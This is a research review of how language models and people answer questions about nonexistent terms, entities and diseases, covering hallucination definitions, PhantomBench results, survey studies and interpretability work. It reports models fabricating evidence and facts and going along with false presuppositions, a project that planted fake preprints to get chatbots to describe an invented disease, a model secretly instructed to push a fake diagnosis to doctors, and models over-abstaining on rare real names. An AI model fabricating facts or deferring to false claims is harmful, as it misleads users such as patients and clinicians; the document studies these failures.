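Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested how often models fail to challenge false presuppositions. They collected about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge, most of them either true or false, and turned each into five requests. The mildest was a neutral question. Stronger versions expressed belief in the claim, and the strongest was a demand for an evidence-based article supporting it. They then used another language model to check whether each response agreed with the claim.

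The study tested models such as GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, most of them both with and without reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Reasoning helped slightly, but the reasoning models still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false presuppositions, and 37% to 70% of those at the strongest level.

The highest figures probably exaggerate the problem, because a request for a supportive article is also a writing assignment, and a person who writes a one-sided essay on request does not necessarily accept its thesis. Still, making up evidence is an error whatever the assignment. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses in which two of the models supported false claims. About 12% contained outright fabricated evidence, almost all of it in reply to the two kinds of writing request.

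In 57% of those 240 cases, the model expressed some uncertainty in its reasoning but still supported the claim in its response. This closely resembles a listener who has doubts and decides not to interrupt, although written reasoning may not be a reliable guide to how a model reached its answer. The claims were mostly about real things, so the study doesn't show what the same models would do with a name like "entermolecule chemistry".

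### Three definitions of hallucination

Researchers define "hallucination" differently, so they would disagree about which answers to questions like these count as hallucinations. Jung and Gonen use the simplest definition, which counts any information a model provides about a nonexistent concept as a hallucination. This makes scoring easy, since the scorer never has to look up a fact.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, define it as a mismatch with a "reference world", the source of truth that the evaluator has chosen. The reference world could be a news article, a database or the real world as experts describe it. The evaluator also needs a rule for what to do when sources conflict. A function *T* then labels each claim *c* in the answer as true, false or unknown. If C(*y*) is the set of claims in an answer *y*, the definition is:

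*y* hallucinates if and only if *T*(*c*) = false for at least one *c* in C(*y*)

In one example, a user asks for the capital of Freedonia, a country in a Marx Brothers film. The system has found a document saying that Freedonia is fictional and has no real capital. A model that names "Freedstadt" as the capital has made a false claim. If it adds that two million people live there, that claim counts as unknown, because the reference world includes no population figure.

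*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) defines a hallucination as a confident error, meaning wrong information given without a suitable qualification. It treats an error with an appropriate hedge as a hypothesis for the user to consider. Under this definition, whether an answer is a hallucination depends on its wording as well as its content.

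The table applies the definitions to four imaginary answers. In the last one, a user asks about a real disease and the model guesses the right year by chance.

| Answer | Any information about a non-existent concept | A false claim in the reference world | A confident error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Levamisole dermatitis would probably be skin inflammation caused by levamisole." | Yes | No | No |
| "Methods in Intelligent Human first met in Vienna in 2009." | Yes | Depends on the reference world | Yes |
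| "Methods in Intelligent Human may have first met in Vienna in 2009." | Yes | No | Depends on whether the hedge is suitable |
| "Doctors first reported levamisole-induced vasculitis in 1978." (a lucky guess) | Does not apply | No | No |

The first row shows the problem with the simplest definition, which puts a correct and carefully worded interpretation in the same category as an invented conference in Vienna. In practice, Jung and Gonen are more lenient than their definition. Their scoring counts only answers that fail to abstain, and they treat breaking a name into its parts to make a guess as a form of abstention. The exception is sensible, but by making it they accept that an answer can give some information about an unfamiliar name.

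The second row depends on whether the evaluator treats the reference world's list of conferences as complete. If so, a conference that isn't on the list does not exist, and the claim about Vienna is false. If the list might be incomplete, the claim is only unknown and, like the answer about the population of Freedonia, isn't counted as a hallucination. Liu and colleagues say explicitly that evaluators should not automatically treat unknown claims as hallucinations. This avoids penalizing correct answers that the evaluator can't verify, but it also means that a completely made-up answer about an undocumented subject can go unpenalized.

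Hedging separates the third row from the second. Liu and colleagues want evaluators to distinguish "X is true" from "X is likely true". Their definition excludes the hedged version unless the model gives something that can be false, such as a probability of 70%. For Yona and colleagues, whether the hedge is appropriate depends on how uncertain the model actually is. A bare "may have" seems too weak a hedge here, because the answer still offers a city and a year, and most readers would assume that the speaker had some reason for choosing them. If the model would name a different city each time it was asked, the honest answer is that it has no idea.

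The two definitions that depend on error don't count the lucky guess as a fault, because it contains no error. But a user who asked ten such questions and got ten guesses would be badly served, even if one turned out right. Fabrication is a more useful word for this fault. A model fabricates when it states an existence claim or a particular claim as known when only the form of the name suggested it, whether or not the claim is true. This definition is harder to apply because a single answer doesn't show what the model based it on. An evaluator would have to ask many similar questions and see how often the model was right.

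Of the three definitions, the one by Liu and colleagues best fits the argument from names, because it assesses claims separately and requires the evaluator to decide what counts as real. It needs an addition to cover confident claims that the evaluator classifies as unknown. Yona and colleagues partly provide this by considering how claims are worded, although their definition still requires an error.

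### A limit on guessing facts

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) treats an idea related to the third premise mathematically. It studies arbitrary facts, which nobody can infer from other facts or from a rule. Its example is a sentence about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a certain place last Tuesday because the place had good reviews. Knowing what other people had for lunch doesn't reveal whether the sentence is true. By contrast, a model can learn the rule behind a systematic fact, such as which of two numbers is larger.

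A model's training text will mention some of these lunches and leave out others. To estimate how many it leaves out, Kalai and Vempala use a method that I. J. Good published in 1953. They count the facts that appear exactly once in the training text and divide by the number of documents. Suppose ten documents each report one lunch. One lunch appears three times, another twice, and five others once each. The estimate is 5/10, so about half of future reports should be about lunches that are not in the training text.

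Their theorem concerns a model that generates text without a prompt. In its simplest form, it says that with at least 99% probability:

hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 × F/H − 7/√*n*

Here M is the share of facts that appear exactly once, F is the number of true facts of this kind, H is the number of possible false ones, and *n* is the number of training documents. Miscalibration measures how far the model's probabilities for generating statements are from the frequencies in the source of the training text. It is 0 if the statements that the model generates with any given probability have an average frequency in that source equal to that probability. It does not measure whether a chatbot's stated confidence is accurate.

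Suppose there are a million documents and half of the facts are one-offs by this measure, so M is 0.5. If there are a million false lunches for every true one, the third term is 300/1,000,000 = 0.0003. The last term is 7/1,000 = 0.007. With miscalibration of 0.05, the hallucination rate is at least 0.5 − 0.05 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 44%.

The bound holds because a well-calibrated model must generate new lunches about as often as they occur in the world. It cannot distinguish true new lunches from false ones, and the false ones are vastly more numerous, so nearly every new lunch it generates is false. A model that repeated only lunches from its training text would have a hallucination rate of 0, but the formula implies that its miscalibration would be at least 0.49. Kalai and Vempala therefore warn against reading the theorem as proof that hallucination is inevitable. Later training can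 reduce hallucinations while making the model less well calibrated.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that poor calibration alone does not prevent hallucination. The deciding factor is innovation, their term for giving any probability to statements outside the training data. Under similar assumptions, a model that innovates will very probably hallucinate, and more training data does not remove the problem as long as the model keeps innovating. They define a "fact" as a statement that the source of the training text could produce, so a sensible new reading of "levamisole dermatitis" could count as a hallucination even though it is true.

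The theorem gives the third premise only limited support, because it assumes something very close to that premise, namely that all unseen facts are equally likely to be true after training. This assumption roughly holds if a model really has no clue to when a disease was first reported. In that case, the theorem shows how much error results from producing dates anyway, but it cannot show that the disease's name contains no clue.

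The same condition does not hold for interpretive claims, since "stew skillet" is much more likely to mean a skillet for cooking stew than a skillet made of stew. Kalai and Vempala similarly allow that if many people have the same lunch every day, a model can learn their habits and hallucinate less often. So the theorem gives no reason to stop a model from guessing what a compound means.

The bound also doesn't explain every kind of fabrication. Kalai and Vempala point out that the title of a published article usually appears in many places, so few titles should occur only once in the training data, and the bound for them is low. Models have still invented titles, perhaps because they have limited capacity to store that data.

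When a question is about something that doesn't exist, it may have no true answer, as with Kalai and Vempala's example prompt "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named". Any list of names would then be false, no matter how often the model had seen real facts in training. The model could still avoid a falsehood by ending with "actually never mind, I have no idea", but Kalai and Vempala note that ordinary training text makes such an ending unlikely.

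## What people and models say about things that do not exist

People also answer questions about things that do not exist, and researchers measured how often long before chatbots. In the late 1970s, interviewers in the Cincinnati area asked residents whether they agreed with people who wanted to repeal the fictitious Public Affairs Act of 1975. About a third of respondents gave an opinion, as Bishop, Oldendick, Tuchfarber and colleagues reported in *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980).

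Those respondents could say they didn't know, but nobody had suggested it. When interviewers first asked other respondents whether they had an opinion on the matter, fewer than one in ten gave one. So most of the opinions depended on the interviewer seeming to expect one.

Schuman and Presser (1980), in *Public Opinion and Public Ignorance*, found much the same with two pieces of real legislation, the Agricultural Trade Act and the Monetary Control Bill. Both were so obscure that hardly anyone could have heard of them, so to most people they were no different from invented laws. Roughly three in ten people gave an opinion when the interviewer didn't offer "don't know" as an answer, and about one in ten did when the interviewer offered it.

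Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious Issues Revisited*, asked the British public about policies that did not exist and also found that a sizeable minority gave opinions. People who said they were interested in politics were more likely to give one, especially if the interviewer had asked about their interest first, presumably because it is awkward to claim an interest in politics and then admit to not knowing about a policy. People who knew more about politics were somewhat less likely to give an opinion.

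### Claiming to know

People can give an opinion about a law without claiming to have heard of it. Psychologists also study when people claim to know things that do not exist, which they call overclaiming. Paulhus, Harms, Bruce and colleagues (2003), in *The Over-Claiming Technique*, asked participants how familiar they were with a long list of people, events, products and other things, a fifth of which did not exist.

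The real items are as important as the fake ones. Let H be the share of real items that somebody claims to know, and F the share of fake items. Two standard formulas then separate knowledge from readiness to claim it:

accuracy: *d*′ = *z*(H) − *z*(F)

bias: *c* = −½ × [*z*(H) + *z*(F)]

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so *z*(.50) is 0 and *z*(.80) is 0.84. Someone who claims to know 80% of the real items and 20% of the fake ones has an accuracy of 1.68 and a bias of 0. Someone who claims to know 95% and 50% has nearly the same accuracy, 1.64, but a bias of −0.82, meaning they are much readier to say they know an item. On a test with only fake items, the second person would look far more ignorant, although the two are about equally good at telling real items from fake ones.

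Paulhus and colleagues found that people with a strong bias towards claiming to know things also scored high on other measures of self-enhancement, but that the bias was unrelated to cognitive ability.

Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015), in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, found that people overclaim most in the subjects they think they know well. In one study, people rated their knowledge of personal finance and then their knowledge of specific financial terms, including invented ones such as "annualized credit". Those who rated their knowledge of personal finance highly claimed to know more of the invented terms, even after the researchers controlled for what they actually knew. In another study, the researchers gave some people an easy quiz to make them think they knew more about geography, and these people then claimed to be familiar with more places that did not exist.

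### Pretence or inference?

The evidence is mixed on whether people pretend to know such things because they don't want to look ignorant. The effect of offering "don't know" fits this explanation, since the offer makes ignorance respectable. The results of warnings fit it less well, because people who are bluffing should stop, or at least become more careful, when told that some of the items are fake. When Atir and colleagues gave such a warning, people who thought of themselves as experts still overclaimed more than others did. The measure that Paulhus and colleagues used also still worked when they warned people.

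The other explanation is that people work out what the question must be about. Schuman and Presser thought that their respondents guessed what an obscure law did and then gave a sensible answer based on that guess. A "Monetary Control Bill" sounds like a measure against inflation, which a person can be for or against. Sturgis and Smith similarly concluded that people looked for a likely meaning and responded to it in light of their party loyalties, rather than answering at random.

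Inference seems the better explanation for people's opinions about laws that do not exist. If they infer what a law does from its name, "I'd be in favour" can be a reasonable reply. The interviewer's form has no box for "in favour, if it does what it sounds like", so it doesn't record any hedge.

Inference doesn't excuse overclaiming in the same way. Someone who says "I have heard of annualized credit" is making a claim about their own past, which they can't infer from the name. Most of these people probably weren't lying either. Both words are familiar from real financial terms, so people could easily mistake familiarity with the words for familiarity with the phrase, particularly if they expect to know such terms.

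### How to make 62,411 things that do not exist

A good test of how models respond to questions about fake things has to vary how much the questions take for granted and include real things for comparison. PhantomBench, a benchmark (standard test set) that Jung and Gonen released in June 2026, does both on a very large scale.

The names are based on 17 collections of real names from medicine, science, law, festivals, elections, accidents and other subjects. A program replaced half of the words in a real term with other words, some real and some spliced together from parts. This produced terms such as "entermolecule chemistry", "pericline circuit", "contempt bonis" and "hemophilia lymphoma".

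To make up names for entities (particular events, works and places), the program attached rarer words to phrases that recur in a category, as in "Methods in Intelligent Human" and "Battle for Wagner". Some of the results, such as "triathlon at the Shooting Championships", are odder than real names.

Jung and Gonen then checked whether each name appeared in Dolma, a public collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, books, code and encyclopedias. They searched for four capitalisations of each name and removed any name they found, which left 36,901 terms and 25,510 entities. Almost half of all the names are medical.

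The four main types of question are about whether the thing exists ("Is there anything called ...?"), what it means, when it first appeared or happened, and where. The last three types assume that the thing exists. For some of the terms, Jung and Gonen also asked about etymology, practical uses and related concepts.

### What the judge counted

Because there were so many answers to read, Jung and Gonen used another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge whether the tested model had abstained in each one. The hallucination rate is the share of answers in which the tested model did not abstain.

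"Abstained" covers a good deal here. In a separate analysis, the judge sorted answers into six categories. The examples below are imaginary answers to the question of when levamisole dermatitis first emerged:

| Category | What the model does | Example | Abstention? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Expresses uncertainty or lack of knowledge | "I can't confirm that this is a recognised condition." | Yes |
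| B | Assumes a mistake and offers a similar term | "You may mean levamisole-induced vasculitis." | Yes |
| C | Asks for context | "Where did you come across this term?" | Yes |
| D | Breaks the name down to make a guess | "Levamisole is a drug and dermatitis is skin inflammation, so it could be a reaction to the drug." | Yes |
| E | Avoids the specific question but treats the thing as real | "It did not emerge at any one time." | Yes |
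| F | Answers as if the thing exists | "Doctors first described it in 1978." | No |

Category E fits awkwardly among the abstentions, because the example gives no date but would still leave a reader believing the disease exists. Under the stricter instructions for the yes-or-no decision, the judge had to count an answer as a hallucination if it gave information about the term "as if it exists" without enough caveats. A type E answer could therefore count as an abstention in one analysis and a hallucination in the other. The judge also had to pick one category per answer, so an answer that guessed at the meaning and then invented a date had to go under D or F.

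The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, seems to have applied its instructions well enough. Four people, one of them an author of the paper, labelled 120 answers, and the judge agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other. But Gemini 2.5 Flash was also one of the models tested, so some of the answers it judged were its own.

### "Does it exist?" and "What does it mean?"

Six models, all small enough for many people to run themselves, answered questions about every name. The table shows their hallucination rates, averaged so that each of the 17 categories counts equally:

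| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0% | 13.8% | 1.4% | 4.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0% | 11.0% | 9.0% | 11.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.8% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 13.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.2% | 24.5% | 12.5% | 20.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.8% | 50.5% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46.5% | 86.7% | 76.7% | 83.5% |
| Average | 16.2% | 33.4% | 22.0% | 28.7% |

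The models differ too much for the averages to describe any one of them well. Across the four types of question, Gemma 3 hallucinated 73.3% of the time and Llama 3.1 only 7.3%. Without Gemma 3, the average falls to about 10% for questions about existence and 23% for questions about meaning. Still, every model did worse when asked what a name meant than when asked whether the thing existed.

Jung and Gonen suggest that models fabricate more when a question presupposes that the thing exists, but this can only be part of the explanation. "When did it first emerge?" presupposes existence just as much as "What does it mean?", yet all six models hallucinated less on questions about dates than on those about meaning. Llama 3.1 was also much more likely to confirm that a fake thing existed than to give a date for it.

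A name like "levamisole dermatitis" suggests a definition but no date, which helps explain the difference between meanings and dates. For the same reason, the 33.4% probably mixes two different kinds of answer. "Levamisole dermatitis is skin inflammation caused by levamisole" would count as a hallucination because it lacks a caveat, and so would a definition with an invented history. Jung and Gonen don't report how many answers were of each kind.

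The extra questions about etymology, uses and related concepts also produced more hallucination than those about dates and places. Jung and Gonen think this is because the former allow a wider range of plausible answers. Some of them also have true answers. One asks for the Greek or Latin root of the term, and "dermatitis" does come from the Greek word for skin, even if levamisole dermatitis does not exist.

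### Bigger models, reasoning models and specialists

Jung and Gonen tested 15 more models, including two of Google's commercial models, on smaller samples of about 700 to 1,200 names, for a total of 21 models. When asked about fake terms, Gemini 2.5 Pro confirmed that the term existed only 2.8% of the time and gave a date 2.3% of the time, but it explained the meaning without enough caveats 35% of the time. With entities such as festivals and elections, it was wrong about existence 29.3% of the time, slightly more often than about meaning. Asking directly whether something exists is therefore not a reliable safeguard, even with a model that answers this question well for terms.

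Larger models did not always hallucinate less. In the Qwen 3 family, hallucination mostly fell as the models grew from 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters, then rose again in the 32-billion version. For questions about where an invented entity was, the rate fell from 33% in the smallest model to 16%, then rose to 43%. Llama's 70-billion version was slightly better than the 8-billion one at denying that fake terms existed (error rates of 10.9% and 14.3%), but almost twice as likely to explain what they meant (50.9% against 26.4%). This may be because a larger model has more related knowledge from which to build a definition, but these results are not enough to tell.

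The reasoning models had the widest gap between questions. When asked directly whether the fake terms existed, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on its low reasoning setting confirmed only 4.1% of them, but when asked where they came from, it named a place for 72.7%. So for at least two-thirds of the terms, the model supplied a place of origin even though it had declined to confirm that the term was real.

The rate for places fell to 43.9% when the reasoning setting was raised to medium, but this may not mean that more reasoning helped. Jung and Gonen counted only finished answers, and on the medium setting the model finished just 24.5% of its answers to questions about places before reaching the length limit. The unfinished answers might have been better or worse, so the lower rate could be due to which answers the model finished.

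Specialist training also gave mixed results. MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma 3, hallucinated on 47% of questions about invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the general model of the same size. BioMistral, a medical version of Mistral, did worse than the original (76% against 67%), and SaulLM, a legal version of Mistral, did much worse than the original on invented legal terms (90% against 64%). A broader comparison, *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025), agrees with the Mistral results. It found that general-purpose models gave hallucination-free medical answers more often than specialised ones, with medians of 76.6% and 51.3%. General-purpose models are often much larger, which could account for some of that difference.

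This resembles what Atir and colleagues found in people who thought of themselves as experts, but the resemblance may be superficial. A model trained to answer thousands of legal questions may just have learned to give an answer whenever it is asked a legal question.

### False statements inside good answers

An abstention can still mislead. Jung and Gonen read 64 answers that counted as abstentions and found that 23 made specific factual claims about something related. Eleven of those 23, or about one in six of all 64, contained something false or non-existent.

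Their examples include answers about a "Delta Air train crash". Gemma 3 simply placed the crash in North Tarrytown, New York. Mistral said the crash was not widely known, but then described a collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport on 1 November 2017. Qwen 3 said there seemed to be no well-documented event of that name, but then mentioned a Delta plane that a train derailment had supposedly grounded in Atlanta.

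The second and third answers are arguably more misleading than they look. Someone who reads "I don't know of that event" has good reason to trust the model a little more, and so is more likely to believe the next sentence. The proportion of one in six is very rough, since it comes from only 64 answers from several models. But the hallucination rates leave out such errors, so they underestimate how often a question about something fake leads to a false statement.

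### What the benchmark says about rare real terms

Errors on program-generated names such as "Battle for Wagner" would matter little if models made errors only on such names. Jung and Gonen therefore compared the fake names with rare real ones, which appeared in Dolma at most 15 times, and common ones, which appeared at least 500 times. They calculated how often each of eight models abstained on each of the four question types, separately for terms and entities, which gave 64 pairs of rates. The rates for fake names had a correlation of 0.755 with those for rare names and 0.322 with those for common names.

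Jung and Gonen conclude that fake names can stand in for rare ones, which are hard to test because somebody has to look up the right answers. That seems reasonable for comparing models, but the evidence is weaker than 64 independent data points would be. The points come from the same eight models, and a generally cautious model will abstain often on both kinds of name. The correlation also doesn't show that models abstain equally often on both. A model could abstain on 90% of fake names and 50% of rare ones and still fit the pattern.

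A model should abstain when asked about a fake name, but someone who asks about a rare disease wants an answer. If a model behaves much the same way in both cases, its caution will improve its PhantomBench score but also stop it from answering questions it may be able to answer. Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 had the lowest hallucination rates, but they also tended to abstain more on common real names. Their low rates might therefore come partly from a general tendency not to answer, the kind of bias that Paulhus and colleagues separated from accuracy in people.

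Some of the names may also refer to real things, as "levamisole dermatitis" does, and Dolma contains nothing written after 2023. A name's absence from Dolma also does not prove that it was absent from a model's training text, which is not public for most of these models. These problems probably affect a small share of the names, because many describe unlikely things, such as a triathlon at the Shooting Championships.

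The age of the models is a bigger limitation. None of the 21 came out in 2026, and most are small. The percentages are good evidence that models of this kind behave very differently depending on the question, but they don't reliably show how often the strongest models of late 2026 invent things. Jung and Gonen noticed that commercial chatbots with web search often abstained on the fake names, but did not measure this.

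### Other tests of made-up names

Earlier benchmarks built their fake names in other ways. *HypoTermQA* (Uluoglakci and Temizel, 2024) had language models invent hypothetical terms and write questions about them. The best models of the time scored between 3% and 11%. *HalluLens* (Bang et al., 2025) mixed up the names of real medicines, plants, animals and bacteria, and also had models make up businesses, events and products. Jung and Gonen object that most earlier tests cover few subjects or depend on a language model for the names. A model-written name might well look natural to other models, which could make the test harder, but it could also reflect patterns particular to the model that wrote it.

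Scores are not comparable between benchmarks, and even small changes of wording within one benchmark can change them a great deal. Hosseini and colleagues presented each of their 200 fake Persian idioms twice, asking once whether it was real and once whether it was fake. DeepSeek-V3 accepted 3.5% of the idioms as real under one wording and 63% under the other. Its two answers agreed for only 38.5% of the idioms.

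The paper is inconsistent about which wording produced which figure. In the main text, models did worse when asked whether an idiom was fake, but the appendix reverses the labels. DeepSeek-V3 tended to give the same answer to both questions, "no" if the main text is right and "yes" if the appendix is, so its judgment of an idiom depended more on the wording of the question than on the idiom.

This part of the Persian test also contained no real idioms, so a model that called everything fake would have scored perfectly. Qwen3-235B rejected fakes fairly well, accepting about 21% on average. But when Hosseini and colleagues gave the model a meaning and asked for a Persian idiom that expressed it, the model made one up almost 70% of the time. GPT-4.1, the best model at rejecting fakes, made up an idiom 17% to 21% of the time.

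### A disease with a bibliography

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented "bixonimania", a condition in which blue light from screens supposedly caused sore eyes and discoloured eyelids. Unlike the names in PhantomBench, bixonimania had sources, because in early 2024 her team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that have not been peer reviewed) about it.

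Anyone who read the preprints would have seen that they were fake. In *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström tells the interviewer, Feltman, that the lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser" and that he worked at a non-existent university in a non-existent city. The methods section included the sentence "This entire paper is made up", and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise for the use of their lab.

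Chatbots described bixonimania, an invented disease, as real. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* relays several replies from April 2024 that *Nature* had reported. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", while Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. Some of the replies were to direct questions about the disease and others to questions about discoloured eyelids. Osmanovic Thunström told Feltman that when she described only the symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, then suggested bixonimania after ruling out other conditions.

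The replies have at least two possible causes. Nothing in the name "bixonimania" suggests eyelids or blue light, and the ending "-mania" suggests, if anything, a psychiatric disorder. So Gemini's explanation must have come from the planted texts or from something in the user's question. Copilot's description could be a guess, because a model could call almost any unfamiliar disease "relatively rare" without having read about it. To tell whether a reply drew on the planted texts or was a guess, somebody would need to ask the same chatbots about a second invented disease with no blog posts or preprints behind it.

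Osmanovic Thunström designed the project to show how text from the web gets into a model's training data. But the April replies came only weeks or months after the planted texts appeared, and companies usually need longer to train and release a model. Chatbots that search the web while answering could have found the texts directly. She also mentions live internet access as a weakness.

If the models did rely on the planted texts, their fault was failing to judge a source, not fabrication in the sense used here, because they had more to go on than the form of a name. People made the same mistake. A peer-reviewed article cited one of the preprints and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. After that, a chatbot could find support for the condition in a real journal. The preprint server has since taken both papers down.

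A patient could also bring up an invented disease with one chatbot after hearing about it from another. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) simulates a consultation between two models. One plays a doctor with a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, and the other plays a patient with a firm belief about what is wrong. At the most extreme level, the patient insists on an invented condition such as "Avernex syndrome". One type of patient argues that other AI systems have already confirmed the diagnosis. The researchers track the doctor's list after every turn, which would show whether an invented disease gets onto it and how much insistence that takes.

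### When the doctor hears it from the machine

*Hallucination by proxy in LLM-assisted differential diagnosis* (2026), by Bastien Le Guellec and colleagues at Lille University Hospital, examines the reverse case, in which the model suggests the invented disease and a doctor has to decide what to do with it. 山下 (2026) reported on the paper for the Japanese outlet ITmedia News in *AIが生成した“存在しない病名”、研修医の44％が信用 見抜けた医師との差は？*.

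Le Guellec and colleagues asked 41 doctors to diagnose a case from brain scans with the help of a language model. They had secretly instructed the model to suggest "neurocadmiumatosis", a disease that does not exist, as the most likely diagnosis. The study measures how doctors respond to such a suggestion, but it can't show how often models invent diseases without being told to.

Eighteen of the 41 doctors (44%) put neurocadmiumatosis on their list of possible diagnoses. All 18 were among the 26 doctors with six months of training in neuroradiology or less (69% of that group). None of the 15 doctors with more training listed it. The groups are small and may have differed in other ways, but the gap is too large to plausibly be due to chance. Sturgis and Smith similarly found that actual knowledge of politics gave people some protection against invented bills.

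The name probably helped. "Neuro-" refers to the nervous system, cadmium is a toxic metal, and "-osis" is a common ending for diseases, so a junior doctor could immediately work out what neurocadmiumatosis would be. The doctors also had some reason to think the disease existed, because it had just appeared in the output of a tool meant to help them. A junior doctor who has not heard of a rare disease has good reason to think that it exists and they have not learned about it.

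Fifteen of the 18 doctors who accepted the fake disease, neurocadmiumatosis, kept the correct diagnosis first and ranked the fake one second or third. Their median confidence in the fake disease was 37%, compared with 80% for the diagnosis they ranked first. With the model's help, accuracy across all 41 doctors also rose from 52% to 61%, and those who accepted the fake disease improved as much as those who rejected it. In a hospital, the fake disease might still have led to a pointless test for cadmium, or to a note in the patient's record that the next doctor would mistake for a real diagnosis.

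## Whether a model can tell that a term is unfamiliar

The junior doctors who listed neurocadmiumatosis reported much less confidence in it than in their first diagnosis, so a colleague reading the list could see which entry to check. A language model's hedges can help in the same way, but only if the model has some signal that separates its guesses from what it has learned. If it hedges every answer equally, a reader can't tell from the hedges which answers to check.

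### Right on average

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 60 right. Model A gives 60% confidence for every answer. Model B gives 90% for 60 answers, of which 54 are right, and 15% for the other 40, of which 6 are right.

Both models are calibrated, because their stated confidence matches how often they are right. But only Model B's confidence helps a reader decide which answers to check, because it separates right answers from wrong ones. This ability is called discrimination, and Yona and colleagues use a model like A to show that a calibrated model can lack it.

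The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is simpler than its name. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random. The AUROC is the probability that the right one has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(right answer has higher confidence) + ½ × P(tie)

Each model has 60 × 40 = 2,400 such pairs. Every pair is a tie for Model A, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as random guessing. For Model B, the right answer has the higher confidence in 54 × 34 = 1,836 pairs, and 528 pairs are ties, so its AUROC is (1,836 + 264) / 2,400 = 0.875. A perfect signal would score 1. Researchers also use the AUROC to measure how well a signal separates other groups, such as names a model knows and names it doesn't.

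### Features for known and unknown names

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) looked for such a signal inside Google's Gemma 2 models. It used sparse autoencoders, which break down the long list of numbers inside a model into "features" that each tend to become active for one recognisable kind of input.

The researchers asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four categories. The main "unknown" feature responded to the misspelled name "Michael Joordan" and to an invented player called Wilson Brown.

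They then altered the features while the smaller model answered questions. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and could make it decline a question about a famous player. Removing that feature's influence made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the "known" feature led the model to make up facts about Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise declined to discuss.

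These features reflect what a model has learned, not what exists. Ferrando and colleagues also tested them on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The "unknown" features were active more often on these titles, although the songs were real.

### How a familiar name gets past "I can't answer"

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku reaches a refusal. They found "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default when a user asks something, and that are suppressed by features for familiar people and topics. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the default stayed active and the model replied that it couldn't find a record of him. Michael Jordan's name suppressed the default, and the model answered "Basketball". When the researchers strengthened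 the "known" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

A familiar name can suppress the model's default of declining to answer, even when the model lacks the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Some of the "known" features were active, apparently because the model recognised his name. Weakening these features enough made the model decline. It also declined, without any intervention, when asked about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors.

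Something similar could happen with "levamisole dermatitis". A model that has read a lot about levamisole might treat the whole name as familiar and supply a date. But Lindsey and colleagues did not test terms like this, and their method gives a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they try. They also had to change the features by far more than the original prompts did, and strengthening the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan.

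### A signal the model may not use

*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) examined this problem of strength in the features from Gemma 2. The "known" and "unknown" features separated known names from unknown ones with AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.75, respectively. Strengthening the "unknown" feature as Ferrando and colleagues had done raised abstentions from 33% to 79% on 400 questions about unknown names. But when Che and Li set it near the top of its natural range, abstentions rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance.

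They also paired questions about known and unknown names. Gemma abstained about 28 percentage points more often on the unknown ones. Che and Li copied a feature's value from an unknown-name question into its known-name partner to see how much of that difference they could produce, then copied in the other direction to see how much they could remove. They repeated this with a broader signal, based on the average difference between the model's internal states for known and unknown names:

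| Signal | Difference produced | Difference removed |
|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" feature, Gemma | 12% | 7% |
| "Known" feature, Gemma | 5% | 20% |
| Average difference, Gemma | 27% | 61% |
| Average difference, Llama 3.1 | 89% | 7% |

None of the four results for single features was reliably different from zero, so although these features indicate unfamiliarity fairly well, they seem to do little to make the model abstain. The broader signal has more influence, but it works differently in the two models. In Llama, it is nearly enough to cause abstention, yet removing it has little effect, perhaps because later parts of the model compensate.

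*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a signal that perfectly separated invented places such as "Norlandia" from real ones. The signal pushed the model towards making something up rather than refusing, but removing it left the model's predictions essentially unchanged.

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) found the same gap in ordinary answers. Brzezinka gave four Polish models the names of famous, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Measures of the concentration of a model's internal activity, taken before it began to answer, separated famous names from invented ones with AUROCs of 0.95 to 1.00. But in 2,520 answers about athletes, two-thirds of them about obscure or invented people, the models refused twice and hedged once.

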